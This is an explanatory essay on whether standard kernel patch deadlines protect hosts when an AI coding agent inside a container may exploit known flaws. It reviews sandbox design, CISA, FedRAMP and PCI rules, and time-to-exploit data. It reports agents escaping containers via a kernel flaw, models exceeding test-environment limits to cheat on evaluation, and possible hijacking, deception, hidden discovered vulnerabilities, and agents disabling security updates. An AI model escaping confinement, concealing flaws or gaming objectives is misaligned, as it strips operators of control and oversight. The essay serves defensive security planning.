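# Do standard patch deadlines hold when the attacker is the AI inside the sandbox?

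## The question and the terms it needs

A company uses an AI system to write and test software. The system runs in a container, a closed-off compartment on one of the company's Linux servers, so that a mistake in its code cannot damage anything else. On the first of the month, the Linux developers publish a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, together with a fix. Company policy gives the server team 30 days to install such fixes. The team plans the work for the third week because a new kernel usually means restarting the server and interrupting every job on it. Until then, the server has a publicly known flaw that the AI system may also have read about.

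Organisations commonly allow themselves 30 to 90 days to fix known flaws. Whether that is safe depends on how fast attackers work. The question here is whether it is still safe when the flaw is in the software that confines an AI agent and the agent itself could exploit it.

The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real incident. On 19 July 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (2026), agents at OpenAI used a publicly known kernel flaw to act outside their container. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later set 30 August as the deadline for organisations to install the fix. The public record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), was published on 4 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has the same date and describes the flaw as already resolved, so the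 fix seems to have come out with the disclosure. The agents used the flaw 15 days after it was published. A company with a 30-day rule could have left it open until 3 August without breaking its own policy. One incident at one AI developer is thin evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the order of events in the invented case is possible.

### What keeps the agent in

The US standards institute NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies from five countries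 add that such systems work towards loosely specified objectives, make long-term plans and operate without continuous human intervention. A coding agent has to run programs to do its job, and many of them are programs it has just written and no person has looked at.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent runs code without access to the rest of the system. The host is the machine and operating system that the sandbox runs on. Containers and virtual machines are the two common kinds of sandbox, and they differ mainly in how much they share with the host.

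The main thing they share, or avoid sharing, is the kernel. The kernel controls memory, files, network connections and hardware, and decides which programs may use each of them. To open a file, for example, an ordinary program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, which the kernel grants or refuses.

A program in a container sees only its own files and processes, but it shares the host's kernel with every other container on the server. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* that the package from which a container starts should hold only the application and the libraries it needs, and that the host's kernel supplies everything else. That kernel both keeps the containers separate and handles requests from the programs in them. If it mishandles some kind of request, a program in a container may be able to gain access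 that the kernel should have refused, up to control of the whole host. Google Cloud has written that traditional Linux containers "are not sandboxes", because programs in them make system calls directly to the host kernel. Most writing about agents uses "sandbox" more loosely and includes containers.

A virtual machine goes further by imitating a whole computer, and it boots its own full kernel, according to the documentation of gVisor, a sandboxing tool from Google. A program that takes over this inner kernel is still inside the virtual machine and must still get through the hypervisor, the layer of host software that imitates the hardware. That layer is relatively thin, and less shared code means fewer places for flaws. The kernel, by contrast, exposes a huge number of interfaces to everything that runs on it, according to a report of the kernel developer James Bottomley's views in LWN,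 a news site for Linux developers.

gVisor's *Security Model* describes one of the designs in between, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. It handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself and may make only a restricted set of calls to the real kernel, so a fault in the substitute does not immediately expose the whole host.

None of these designs removes shared software altogether. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a host kernel flaw that breached the isolation of virtual machines too. The choice of sandbox affects how many flaws threaten an agent's confinement, but some will under any choice, and for those the speed of patching matters.

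Containers also make it easy to misjudge how well patched a system is. Operators usually update a container by destroying it and starting a new one from an updated package, and Chandramouli and colleagues note that some organisations do this weekly or daily. But the package doesn't include the kernel, so a company can rebuild its agent's container every morning from the newest components and still run it on a kernel from last spring. Often another team is responsible for the kernel and updates it on a different schedule.

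### Flaws, fixes and deadlines

A vulnerability is an error in software that lets someone do what the software's design should forbid. An exploit is a program, or a sequence of inputs, that uses the vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes a proof of concept that only crashes the faulty program from a working exploit that gains control of it. The crash is a recognisable halfway point in developing an exploit, because it proves that the attacker has located the flaw and can trigger it on demand.

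When a reported vulnerability goes on record, it receives a CVE, a public identifier made up of a year and a number, such as CVE-2026-53362 in the OpenAI case. Software makers, scanning tools and server teams all use this identifier to refer to the same flaw. Anyone else can search for it too.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when an attacker finds or exploits it. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public, or already has a fix, but remains open on some systems. N is the number of days since it came out. Although N-days usually have a fix, Xiao and colleagues argue that they are in some respects more dangerous than zero-days, because a published fix shows attackers where to look. A fix changes particular lines of a program, so comparing the old and new versions reveals where the error was. With Linux, anyone can make this comparison because both versions are public source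 code.

The patch gap is the time from when a fix becomes publicly visible to when it is running on a given machine. A remediation deadline is the longest time that a rule or policy allows for fixing a known vulnerability. If a server team has a 30-day deadline, its compliance report will look the same whether its typical gap is six days or 29.

A deadline also covers only the part of the patch gap that the organisation controls. If a fix is in the public source code for two weeks before the maker releases a version that customers can install, those two weeks are part of the gap, but no customer's policy can shorten them.

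### Two clocks

Whether a patch deadline is safe depends on how two durations compare. The defender's clock runs from the publication of a fix until the fix is running on the host. The attacker's clock runs from the moment the flaw is knowable until an exploit works. A flaw can be knowable before it is announced, because a change in public source code can reveal it.

Let D be the length of the defender's clock and A the length of the attacker's, both in days. If the two clocks start together, the host is exposed to a working exploit for D − A days, or not at all if A is larger. Sometimes the flaw can be known before any fix is public. If that head start is H days, the exposure becomes D + H − A days.

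Suppose a host gets its fix on the last day a 30-day policy allows, with no head start. If an exploit takes 45 days to build, the policy holds with 15 days to spare. If it takes two days, the host is exposed for 28. Older cases were often closer to the 45-day example. WannaCry, the malicious program that spread across Windows computers in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix, by Xiao and colleagues' count, so a 30-day deadline would have been short enough to stop it, unlike a 90-day one.

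The same study gives recent figures for both clocks, taken from the Firefox browser. Among the fixes it examined, the median wait between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public source code and the release that contained it was 19 days. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, built its fastest working exploit in just under an hour, though it built none for ten of the 18 fixes. The researchers tested the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, not the complete browser, and neither is a host kernel. Even so, an hour is far shorter than 19 days, and ordinary users could not install a fix until that wait was over.

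A deadline is safe, then, only if the defender's time is usually shorter than the attacker's, or if something else stops the attacker. The "usually" is needed because a policy covers hundreds of flaws and nobody knows A in advance for any of them. But a policy can succeed on most flaws and still fail on the one that gives the attacker access to the host, so the damage a failure could do matters as well as how often failures happen.

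The "something else" could be a second barrier, such as a virtual machine around the container, or monitoring that halts the agent in time. An outside attacker could also be slowed by the other steps of a real attack. Besides building the exploit, Xiao and colleagues point out, an attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which all take time and resources. An agent that already runs code on the vulnerable host doesn't need to find a target or deliver the exploit remotely, so part of the delay that protects an ordinary server is missing.

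### How the agent becomes the attacker

It may seem odd to list a company's own tool among its attackers. There are three ways in which it can become one.

The agent may pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its user gave it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an agent might engage in strategic deception, either by misrepresenting its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint, or by concealing vulnerabilities it discovers. Concealment matters for patching because a company that relies on its coding agent to report weaknesses in its systems could get no warning about a vulnerability in the kernel the agent runs on.

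An agent can be hijacked even when its goals are sound. NIST defines hijacking as an attack in which someone places malicious instructions in data that the agent may take in, causing it to do harmful things its operator never intended. A coding agent reads web pages, bug reports and other people's code, so an attacker has many places to put such instructions. The harmful intention comes from a human, who exploits the agent's position inside the sandbox. NIST's request for information lists models with deliberately planted backdoors as a separate risk. For patching purposes, this risk is similar to hijacking, except that the outsider's influence was built into the model beforehand.

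The agent may also exceed its limits while pursuing its assigned task. Specification gaming occurs when a system meets its objective as literally stated, but in a way its designers did not want. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. This would lengthen the patch gap without any hostile purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the limits of a test environment to cheat on their evaluation.

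These routes call for different precautions. Filtering malicious text out of what an agent reads does not stop an agent that oversteps unprompted, and wording the task more carefully is a poor defence against a hijacker. Once a kernel fix is running, it closes the flaw to an agent with a goal of its own, a hijacked agent and an overzealous one. This is a large part of why the timing of fixes deserves attention even from people who disagree about which of the three is likely.

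### Flaws that no deadline reaches

Patch deadlines apply only to known flaws with fixes. A zero-day has no fix to install, so the deadline has not started and cannot protect against it. This limit has become more pressing. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had found and exploited 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel, at a cost of roughly $1,280 per flaw. Each flaw let an ordinary program gain full control of the machine. Even the strictest patching policy could not have protected against any that had no fix at the time.

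The boundary is not always sharp. Most companies get Linux as a distribution, a version that a supplier such as Ubuntu or Red Hat assembles and maintains, and a flaw can become public before a given supplier has a fix ready. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) described such a case in October, with a kernel flaw that Anthropic had already exploited. The flaw was an N-day by the usual definition because it was public, but a company whose hosts ran an affected version from either supplier had no fix to install, whatever its deadline.

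## Where 30- to 90-day deadlines come from and what they assume

When a flaw has a fix, a company's deadline for installing it often comes from an outside rule. Governments set these rules for their agencies and suppliers, the payment card industry for businesses that take cards, and certification schemes for anyone who wants the certificate. The rules differ in how many days they allow, what starts the clock and which flaws they cover. On a sandbox host, which flaws a rule covers can matter more than how many days it allows.

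### The main rules

The 30- and 90-day limits appear together in the rules of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government agencies. FedRAMP (2018) required cloud providers to mitigate high-risk vulnerabilities within 30 days, moderate ones within 90 and low ones within 180. These limits applied to vulnerabilities the provider had discovered, and providers had to scan their systems only once a month, so a flaw could be public for weeks before its deadline started to run. The same guide also required providers to install security updates within 30 days of release, even for minor flaws. Since June 2026 FedRAMP has kept its older guidance online for reference only, according to FedRAMP's *Collaborative ConMon*, while it moves providers to new rules.

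PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires them to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within one month of release, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities*. Each business decides for itself which vulnerabilities are critical and sets its own schedule for the rest based on its assessment of the risk. The council went back to applying the one-month limit only to critical vulnerabilities in version 4.0.1, as it announced in *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. That version was still current in September 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (2026).

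This freedom particularly affects kernel flaws, many of which are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the server. A business that runs only its own software on its servers could reasonably rank such a flaw below critical and take its time fixing it. If the business then puts a coding agent on one of those servers, that ranking no longer makes sense, because the agent runs programs there all day and the business does not fully control it. The business may not think to rank the flaw again, since the flaw itself has not changed.

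The UK's norm is about half as long. *Cyber Essentials* (2026), a certification scheme from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), allows 14 days from the release of an update. The limit applies to flaws that the supplier calls critical or high-risk, that score at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the common severity scale, or that the supplier hasn't rated. Since April 2026, an organisation that fails the questions on timely updates fails the whole assessment, according to IASME's *Important Update*. NCSC says it chose 14 days because a longer wait would be a serious security risk and a shorter one might not be practical. That is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't rest on any stated estimate of how long an exploit takes to build.

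The kernel flaw in the OpenAI incident was published on 4 July, and agents used it on 19 July. If the flaw met the severity test and a company's Linux supplier had released an update on 4 July, the 14-day limit would have expired on 18 July, one day before the agents acted. If the supplier had released the update two days later, the limit would have expired on 20 July, one day after the agents acted.

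CISA instead sorted flaws by whether attackers were using them. It issues binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow. BOD 19-02 covered critical and high-severity flaws that CISA's own scans found on internet-facing systems. In 2021 CISA added *BOD 22-01*, which set up the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021, on both internal and internet-facing systems. CISA did not penalise agencies that missed the dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

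The case for the catalog was that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, so agencies could stop spending effort on thousands of flaws that nobody would ever exploit. A flaw enters the catalog only if it has a CVE number, a clear remedy and reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild. CISA distinguishes this from exploitation in a laboratory, so a kernel flaw would not qualify just because an AI developer's test showed that its model could exploit it. Evidence of exploitation in the wild usually appears only after at least one victim has been attacked. In the OpenAI case, CISA's due date of 30 August fell six weeks after the agents had used the flaw.

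### Why anyone waits

Patches sometimes break working systems. CISA allows for this even when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Under BOD 22-01, it would remove a vulnerability from the KEV catalog if the supplier's update caused a worse problem than the vulnerability itself, and restore it once the supplier had fixed the update.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, made an early attempt to put numbers on this trade-off. Their model compares the expected cost of patching on a given day with the expected cost of leaving the system unpatched. Let F(t) be the chance, t days after release, that a patch which still looks sound will turn out to be faulty. Let B(t) be the chance that leaving the flaw open leads to a breach. P is the cost of installing the patch, R the cost of recovering from a bad one, and K the cost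 of recovering from a breach. The administrator should patch on the first day when

F(t) × R + P ≤ B(t) × K

F(t) falls as other people install the patch and report problems. B(t) rises, at least at first, as knowledge of the flaw and ready-made attack tools spread. The best day to patch is when the two sides eventually meet. If installation costs almost nothing and a breach costs C times as much to clean up as a bad patch, the condition simplifies to F(t) ≤ C × B(t).

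Beattie and colleagues estimated F(t) from 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. They found no patch to assess for 24 of the entries. Of the 112 patches they found, suppliers revised or withdrew 20 (18%). The median time before a supplier announced a problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. The rate at which bad patches were discovered changed noticeably at about 10 days and again at about 30, so Beattie and colleagues recommended patching at one of those two points. The later one matches the common 30-day rule, though that may be a coincidence.

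How good this advice is depends on the chance and cost of a breach. Suppose a new patch has an 18% chance of being faulty, and a breach would cost as much to clean up as a bad patch. Installing the patch on the first day then makes sense only if the chance of a breach is at least 18%. If a breach would cost ten times as much, a 1.8% chance is enough.

The researchers had no general figure for B(t) to put into the formula because many victims never reported attacks and nobody could count all the vulnerable machines. They left each administrator to estimate the risk locally. The 10- and 30-day recommendations therefore come from data on faulty patches alone. They are estimates of when a patch becomes safe to trust and don't account for how fast attackers work. The researchers did consider immediate patching appropriate for a site with a very high risk of attack and enough staff to test patches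 itself.

A server that runs agents is closer to that end of the scale than an ordinary internal server. B(t) may be substantial from the first day, because the possible attacker is already running code on the machine and the Firefox experiments showed that a model can sometimes build an exploit within an hour. K could also be large if the host holds credentials or other customers' data. A bad patch may also do less damage. If a machine runs only disposable sandboxes, a faulty kernel may lose no more than a few jobs, whereas on a payroll server it could be a disaster.

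The 18% figure is about 25 years old and comes from a small sample, so it is a poor guide to how often patches fail today. Beattie and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that waiting would work much less well if everybody waited for others to find the bad patches.

### BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, that sets deadlines by risk. It revokes both earlier directives, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA (2026) cited AI as one reason for the change, warning that the use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between the release of a patch and its exploitation. Agencies had until 7 August to update their policies and must follow the new timelines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026).

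The directive binds federal civilian agencies, apart from national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. The law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that it does not apply to contractors, though agencies must review their contracts with companies that run systems for them. CISA's acting director urged everyone else to adopt similar policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Most companies that run agents can therefore choose whether to follow the directive.

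An agency works out its deadline from four yes-or-no questions. The definitions here follow CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University:

- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog?
- Is the machine publicly exposed, so that unauthenticated or untrusted parties can get to it over a public network such as the internet?
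- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets and preparing the exploit to delivering and running it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the vulnerable software, or see everything on the system, instead of gaining only partial control or information?

CISA publishes its answers on the catalog, automation and impact for every CVE, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). The agency has to answer the question about exposure itself, because it concerns the machine and the other three concern the flaw. The sixteen possible combinations lead to these deadlines:

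| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
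| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check is a search for signs that someone has already broken in. "Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, with no limit in days. Under this system, a listed flaw gets at most 14 days, while an unlisted one may get anything from three days to no fixed date.

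CISA has shortened the deadlines for a small number of dangerous flaws and relaxed the others so that agencies have time to fix the dangerous ones quickly. This is probably a better use of a server team's time than a flat 30-day deadline for every flaw. How well it works on a particular machine depends on whether the four answers describe the danger there.

### One kernel flaw, several deadlines

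Suppose a flaw in a host's kernel gives total control to someone who can already run a program on the machine. The flaw is not in the KEV catalog, and CISA has judged that attackers cannot automate the whole attack. That judgment is plausible for this kind of flaw because attackers first need some other way onto the machine.

The deadline is 14 days if the host is publicly exposed and the next system upgrade if it is not. A team that upgrades its unexposed hosts once a year could leave the flaw open for most of that year and still comply.

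Now suppose somebody exploits the flaw and CISA adds it to the catalog. The deadline becomes 14 days for the unexposed host, and three days with a forensic check for the exposed one. The unexposed host had no deadline until there was evidence of an attack on someone else, even though the flaw was already public and gave the same control over the machine.

The deadline also depends heavily on whether the attack can be automated. If CISA had judged that it could, the unlisted flaw would get 60 days on an unexposed host and three days on an exposed one. Once the flaw was in the catalog, the deadline would be three days on both hosts, with a forensic check.

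The right answer on automation is unclear for a host with an agent inside. CISA gives one answer per flaw for the whole country, and it assumes an attacker who has to find a target and deliver the exploit. An agent in a container on the vulnerable host doesn't need to do either. If it can also write the exploit without human help, the attack on that host is automatic in the ordinary sense, but CISA's published answer may still be no.

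### FedRAMP's new timeframes

CISA's directive also led FedRAMP to bring forward its new vulnerability rules. FedRAMP had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. They will now become mandatory on 7 December 2026, and the grace period will end on 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow them. It called the old monthly scanning process "insufficient".

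FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) replaces the 30-, 90- and 180-day deadlines with timeframes that range from 12 hours to 192 days. The time allowed depends on the provider's certification class, how badly an attack would affect government customers, whether exploitation is likely, and whether the flaw is reachable from the internet. Class D has the shortest timeframes.

A provider whose hosts serve several agencies could have the same kernel flaw. If the flaw is likely to be exploitable but not reachable from the internet, and an attack could have a debilitating effect on more than one agency, a Class B provider has eight days and a Class D provider has one. If an attack could debilitate only one agency, the deadlines are 32 and eight days, respectively. These deadlines are much tighter than "next system upgrade", and for the worst cases much tighter than the old 30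 days.

These timeframes are also less strict than they appear. FedRAMP says providers "should" meet them, and the count begins when the provider has evaluated the flaw, for which FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) allows a further seven days in Class B and two in Class D. A provider can also meet the timeframe by reducing the possible harm without removing the flaw. For flaws in the KEV catalog, however, FedRAMP expects providers to fix them by CISA's due dates even if they have already been fully mitigated.

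FedRAMP is stricter than CISA about automation. It requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the provider has evidence otherwise. An agency that applied this assumption under BOD 26-04 would have to fix the kernel flaw on an unexposed host within 60 days, instead of at the next upgrade.

### Is a machine that runs an agent "exposed"?

The coding agent in the invented case runs on a company server that nobody outside the company can connect to. The server's owner would say it is not publicly exposed, and would be right under CERT/CC's definition, which requires that an unauthenticated or untrusted party have access to the machine through a public network. An agent may well count as untrusted, but it is already on the machine because the company put it there.

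A company that sells sandboxes as a service, by contrast, lets customers send work to its hosts over the internet, and any customer could be a stranger using a stolen credit card. Most people would call those hosts exposed, though a company that authenticates its customers could dispute that. The same kernel flaw could therefore have a 14-day deadline at a company that sells sandboxes and no fixed deadline at one that runs an equally capable agent for its own staff.

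FedRAMP uses a broader test that comes closer to covering an AI inside a sandbox. It wants providers to consider whether a flaw is reachable from the internet, rather than whether the machine is accessible from it. For example, an outsider can't connect to a database on a private network, but text they type into a public web form may be passed to the database and do damage there. FedRAMP counts a flaw in such a system as internet-reachable.

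A hijacked agent resembles this case, since the attacker's planted text leads to harm on a machine the attacker could not connect to. But FedRAMP's test is whether processing the incoming data triggers the flaw, and the planted text can affect the kernel only if the agent acts on it, perhaps by writing and running a program. A cautious provider would probably still call the flaw reachable, but one with a large backlog of patches could argue that it is not.

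Neither test works for an agent that oversteps its limits without outside prompting, because there may be no hostile data from the internet. FedRAMP suggests filtering out dangerous input before it reaches the vulnerable system, but in this case there would be nothing to filter out. Both tests measure how easily an outsider can get in, which is useful for a web server but covers only part of the risk on a host that runs an agent.

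Since agencies answer the exposure question themselves, an organisation that follows the directive voluntarily could treat every machine that runs an agent as exposed. The deadline for the kernel flaw in the example would then be 14 days instead of "next system upgrade". This needs no new rule, but it stretches the definition, and an auditor who compares machines against the written wording would not require it.

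### What organisations manage in practice

All these figures are deadlines. The best-known measure of how organisations actually patch is Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog. The 2026 edition found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

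So a full fix typically takes longer than the 30 days that many policies allow, and about three times the two weeks that federal agencies had under BOD 22-01. Most of the organisations in the data were presumably not bound by CISA's dates, but attackers are known to use these flaws, and CISA has told everyone to fix them first. An unlisted kernel flaw on an internal server would normally get lower priority, so companies are unlikely to fix it faster.

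The security company Qualys supplied some of the underlying data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion anonymised records of vulnerabilities and their repair, collected over four editions of the report. In the fuller text that RedGem republished, 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9%, or roughly 47 million cases, looked likely to stay open indefinitely.

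In the same analysis, the median time from detection to repair is only nine days, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because the two figures measure different things. Nine days would be the typical time to fix one flaw on one machine, and 43 days the time an organisation takes to deal with a flaw everywhere it occurs. If so, organisations fix most machines fairly quickly and take weeks over the rest. A host whose kernel update requires a restart and interrupts jobs for a day could easily be among the last to be patched, and an agent running on that host needs only that one machine to be unpatched.

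Organisations closed more vulnerabilities than in any earlier year, and the nine-day median held steady, so the decline does not seem to come from a lack of effort. The number of flaws grew faster than the capacity to fix them. Verizon concluded, as CyberScoop reported, that organisations often have more flaws to patch than they have time for.

This is a serious objection to shortening every deadline. A team that already needs 43 days won't manage three just because a policy requires it, and if it tries to patch every flaw that fast, it will probably neglect some that matter more. CISA's answer is to free up time by postponing the flaws that look least urgent. Its four questions can place an unlisted kernel flaw on an internal server that runs an agent in that group, even if the agent could use the flaw to take over the machine.

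## What time-to-exploit figures measure

Organisations that take a median of 43 days to patch are too slow only if attackers usually need less time. The most quoted evidence on how long attackers need comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. Mandiant measures time-to-exploit from the release of a flaw's patch to the first observed exploitation. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to about −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation came about a week before the patch on average. The average covers a particular set of flaws and is a poor guide to how long a server team has to patch any one of them, so a negative figure does not by itself show that every patch deadline is too long.

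### Mandiant's average

| Period | Average time-to-exploit | Flaws in the sample | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | Not given | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | Not given | Not given |

*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) described the 60 flaws from 2018–19, and Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* gives the averages up to 2022. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports 97 zero-days among 138 flaws for 2023. The last two averages appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), which does not give the number of flaws behind them. Both averages are counted from the patch and are negative,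 so they must include zero-days.

A small invented example shows how such an average behaves. Suppose attackers exploited ten flaws in a year. They used three of them 120, 90 and 60 days before the patch, and first used the other seven between 3 and 60 days after it. The average is

(−120 − 90 − 60 + 3 + 12 + 20 + 28 + 35 + 42 + 60) / 10 = −7 days

But seven of the ten flaws had a patch before anyone exploited them, and three of those went unexploited for more than a month after the patch. A team that always patched on day 14 would have fixed five of the ten before they were exploited, and a team that always patched on day 30 would have fixed three. Without the flaw that was exploited 120 days before its patch, the average would be about +6 days.

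Mandiant's real averages are sensitive in the same way. In the 2021–22 sample, seven flaws still had no patch. Their times would have become more negative until a patch arrived, so Mandiant stopped counting at the end of the year. Without that cap, the average for all 246 flaws would have been 20 days instead of 32, according to Duo.

A positive average can mislead too. In 2023 the average was five days, but attackers used 70% of the flaws before any patch existed. Of the 41 N-days (flaws first used after a patch was available), they exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Defenders therefore had no time to patch most of the flaws and more than a week to patch most of the others, so the five-day average describes few of them.

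Mandiant reports the mean time-to-exploit. In 2018–19 the mean was 63 days, but the median was negative because most of the exploited vulnerabilities were zero-days. The mean becoming negative in 2024 therefore does not mark when attackers began exploiting most of these vulnerabilities before a patch was available. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a chart that compares Mandiant's figures with patching times, makes this mistake by treating a negative value as the median.

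Google Cloud counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so their number did not grow overall as the average time-to-exploit fell below zero. The fall from 5 to −7 days probably also has other causes, such as attackers using some zero-days for longer before a patch appeared.

Part of the longer decline may come from a change in which flaws Mandiant counted. The 2018–19 sample included old flaws that attackers first used in that period. One had a CVE number from 2010 and was first seen exploited in 2019. If its patch also dated from 2010 and Mandiant kept it in the average, that flaw alone raised the average by around 50 days. The samples for 2021–22 and 2023 contained only flaws disclosed in those years, so no flaw in them could have had such a long delay.

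Some of the speed-up is probably real, though. Attackers first used 23 of the 93 N-days in the 2021–22 sample more than six months after the patch, compared with only two of the 41 in 2023.

### The same attacks on other clocks

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, added 884 to its own list in 2025, while CISA added 245 to the KEV catalog. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) measures time to exploitation from the CVE's publication, whether or not a patch is available. It counts a flaw in the year when evidence of its exploitation first appears, however old the flaw is. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) repeats the analysis for the first half of 2026.

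| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The other rows matter more for choosing a deadline than the 29% that made the headlines. If every flaw had a patch on the day its CVE appeared, a team that installed every patch that day in 2025 would have fixed 71% of these flaws before the first known exploitation. A team that took 31 days would have fixed 62% in time. Same-day patching would therefore have made a difference for only one flaw in eleven. In the first half of 2026 it would have made a difference for about one in seven, so speed within the first month matters more now than in 2025.

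A 90-day deadline does much worse. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A team that used all 90 days would now be too late for more than half of the flaws on VulnCheck's list.

VulnCheck points out that not every flaw in the first row was a zero-day. A supplier may have fixed a flaw quietly long before anyone gave it a CVE number. VulnCheck itself published the CVEs for 81 of the flaws on its 2025 list. If researchers request a number because they have seen an attack, the flaw will always seem to have been exploited by the day of publication. This may be one reason VulnCheck has 256 flaws in that row for 2025, while Google Cloud counted only 90 zero-days that year.

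Rapid7, another security company, reports in its *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) that newly disclosed flaws scoring at least 7 out of 10 for severity were listed in the KEV catalog a median of five days after publication. The mean was 28.5 days, according to *The find-fix asymmetry*, so a minority of the flaws must have waited far longer than five days.

Rapid7 counts the days until CISA lists a flaw, which can be well after the first attack. Its figure also leaves out old flaws. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* counts 94 flaws with CVE numbers from 2024 or earlier among the 241 that CISA added to its catalog in 2025. A figure for last year also misses any flaw disclosed that year that CISA has not listed yet. The five-day median therefore describes severe new flaws that CISA listed quickly, and is not a reason to expect an attack on a typical flaw within five days.

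Different methods can give very different figures for the same flaw. In the OpenAI incident, the agents used the kernel flaw on 19 July, 15 days after its publication. Mandiant's and VulnCheck's methods would both give 15 days if the fix came out with the disclosure and nobody had used the flaw earlier. Rapid7's method would give about 43 days if CISA listed the flaw around 16 August, allowing the usual two weeks before its due date of 30 August. If a Linux supplier released its own patch on 14 July, counting from that patch would give only five days.

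Even the date a flaw became public is often uncertain. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that a flaw takes 15 days on average to appear in the US National Vulnerability Database, the main source for many scanning tools. A server team that relies on such a tool could start its own count two weeks late.

jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) examines these problems in a popular website of the same name, which shows time-to-exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. The site defines the end of the period as confirmed exploitation in one place and as the availability of an exploit in another. It also starts from CVE dates, which can be far from the real disclosure: one CVE from 1999 covers a flaw that became public in 1983. Few organisations systematically recorded exploitation in 2018, when the chart begins. If a tracker set up in 2021 noticed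 attacks on a flaw from 2018, the flaw could seem to have gone unexploited for three years even if attackers had used it from the start.

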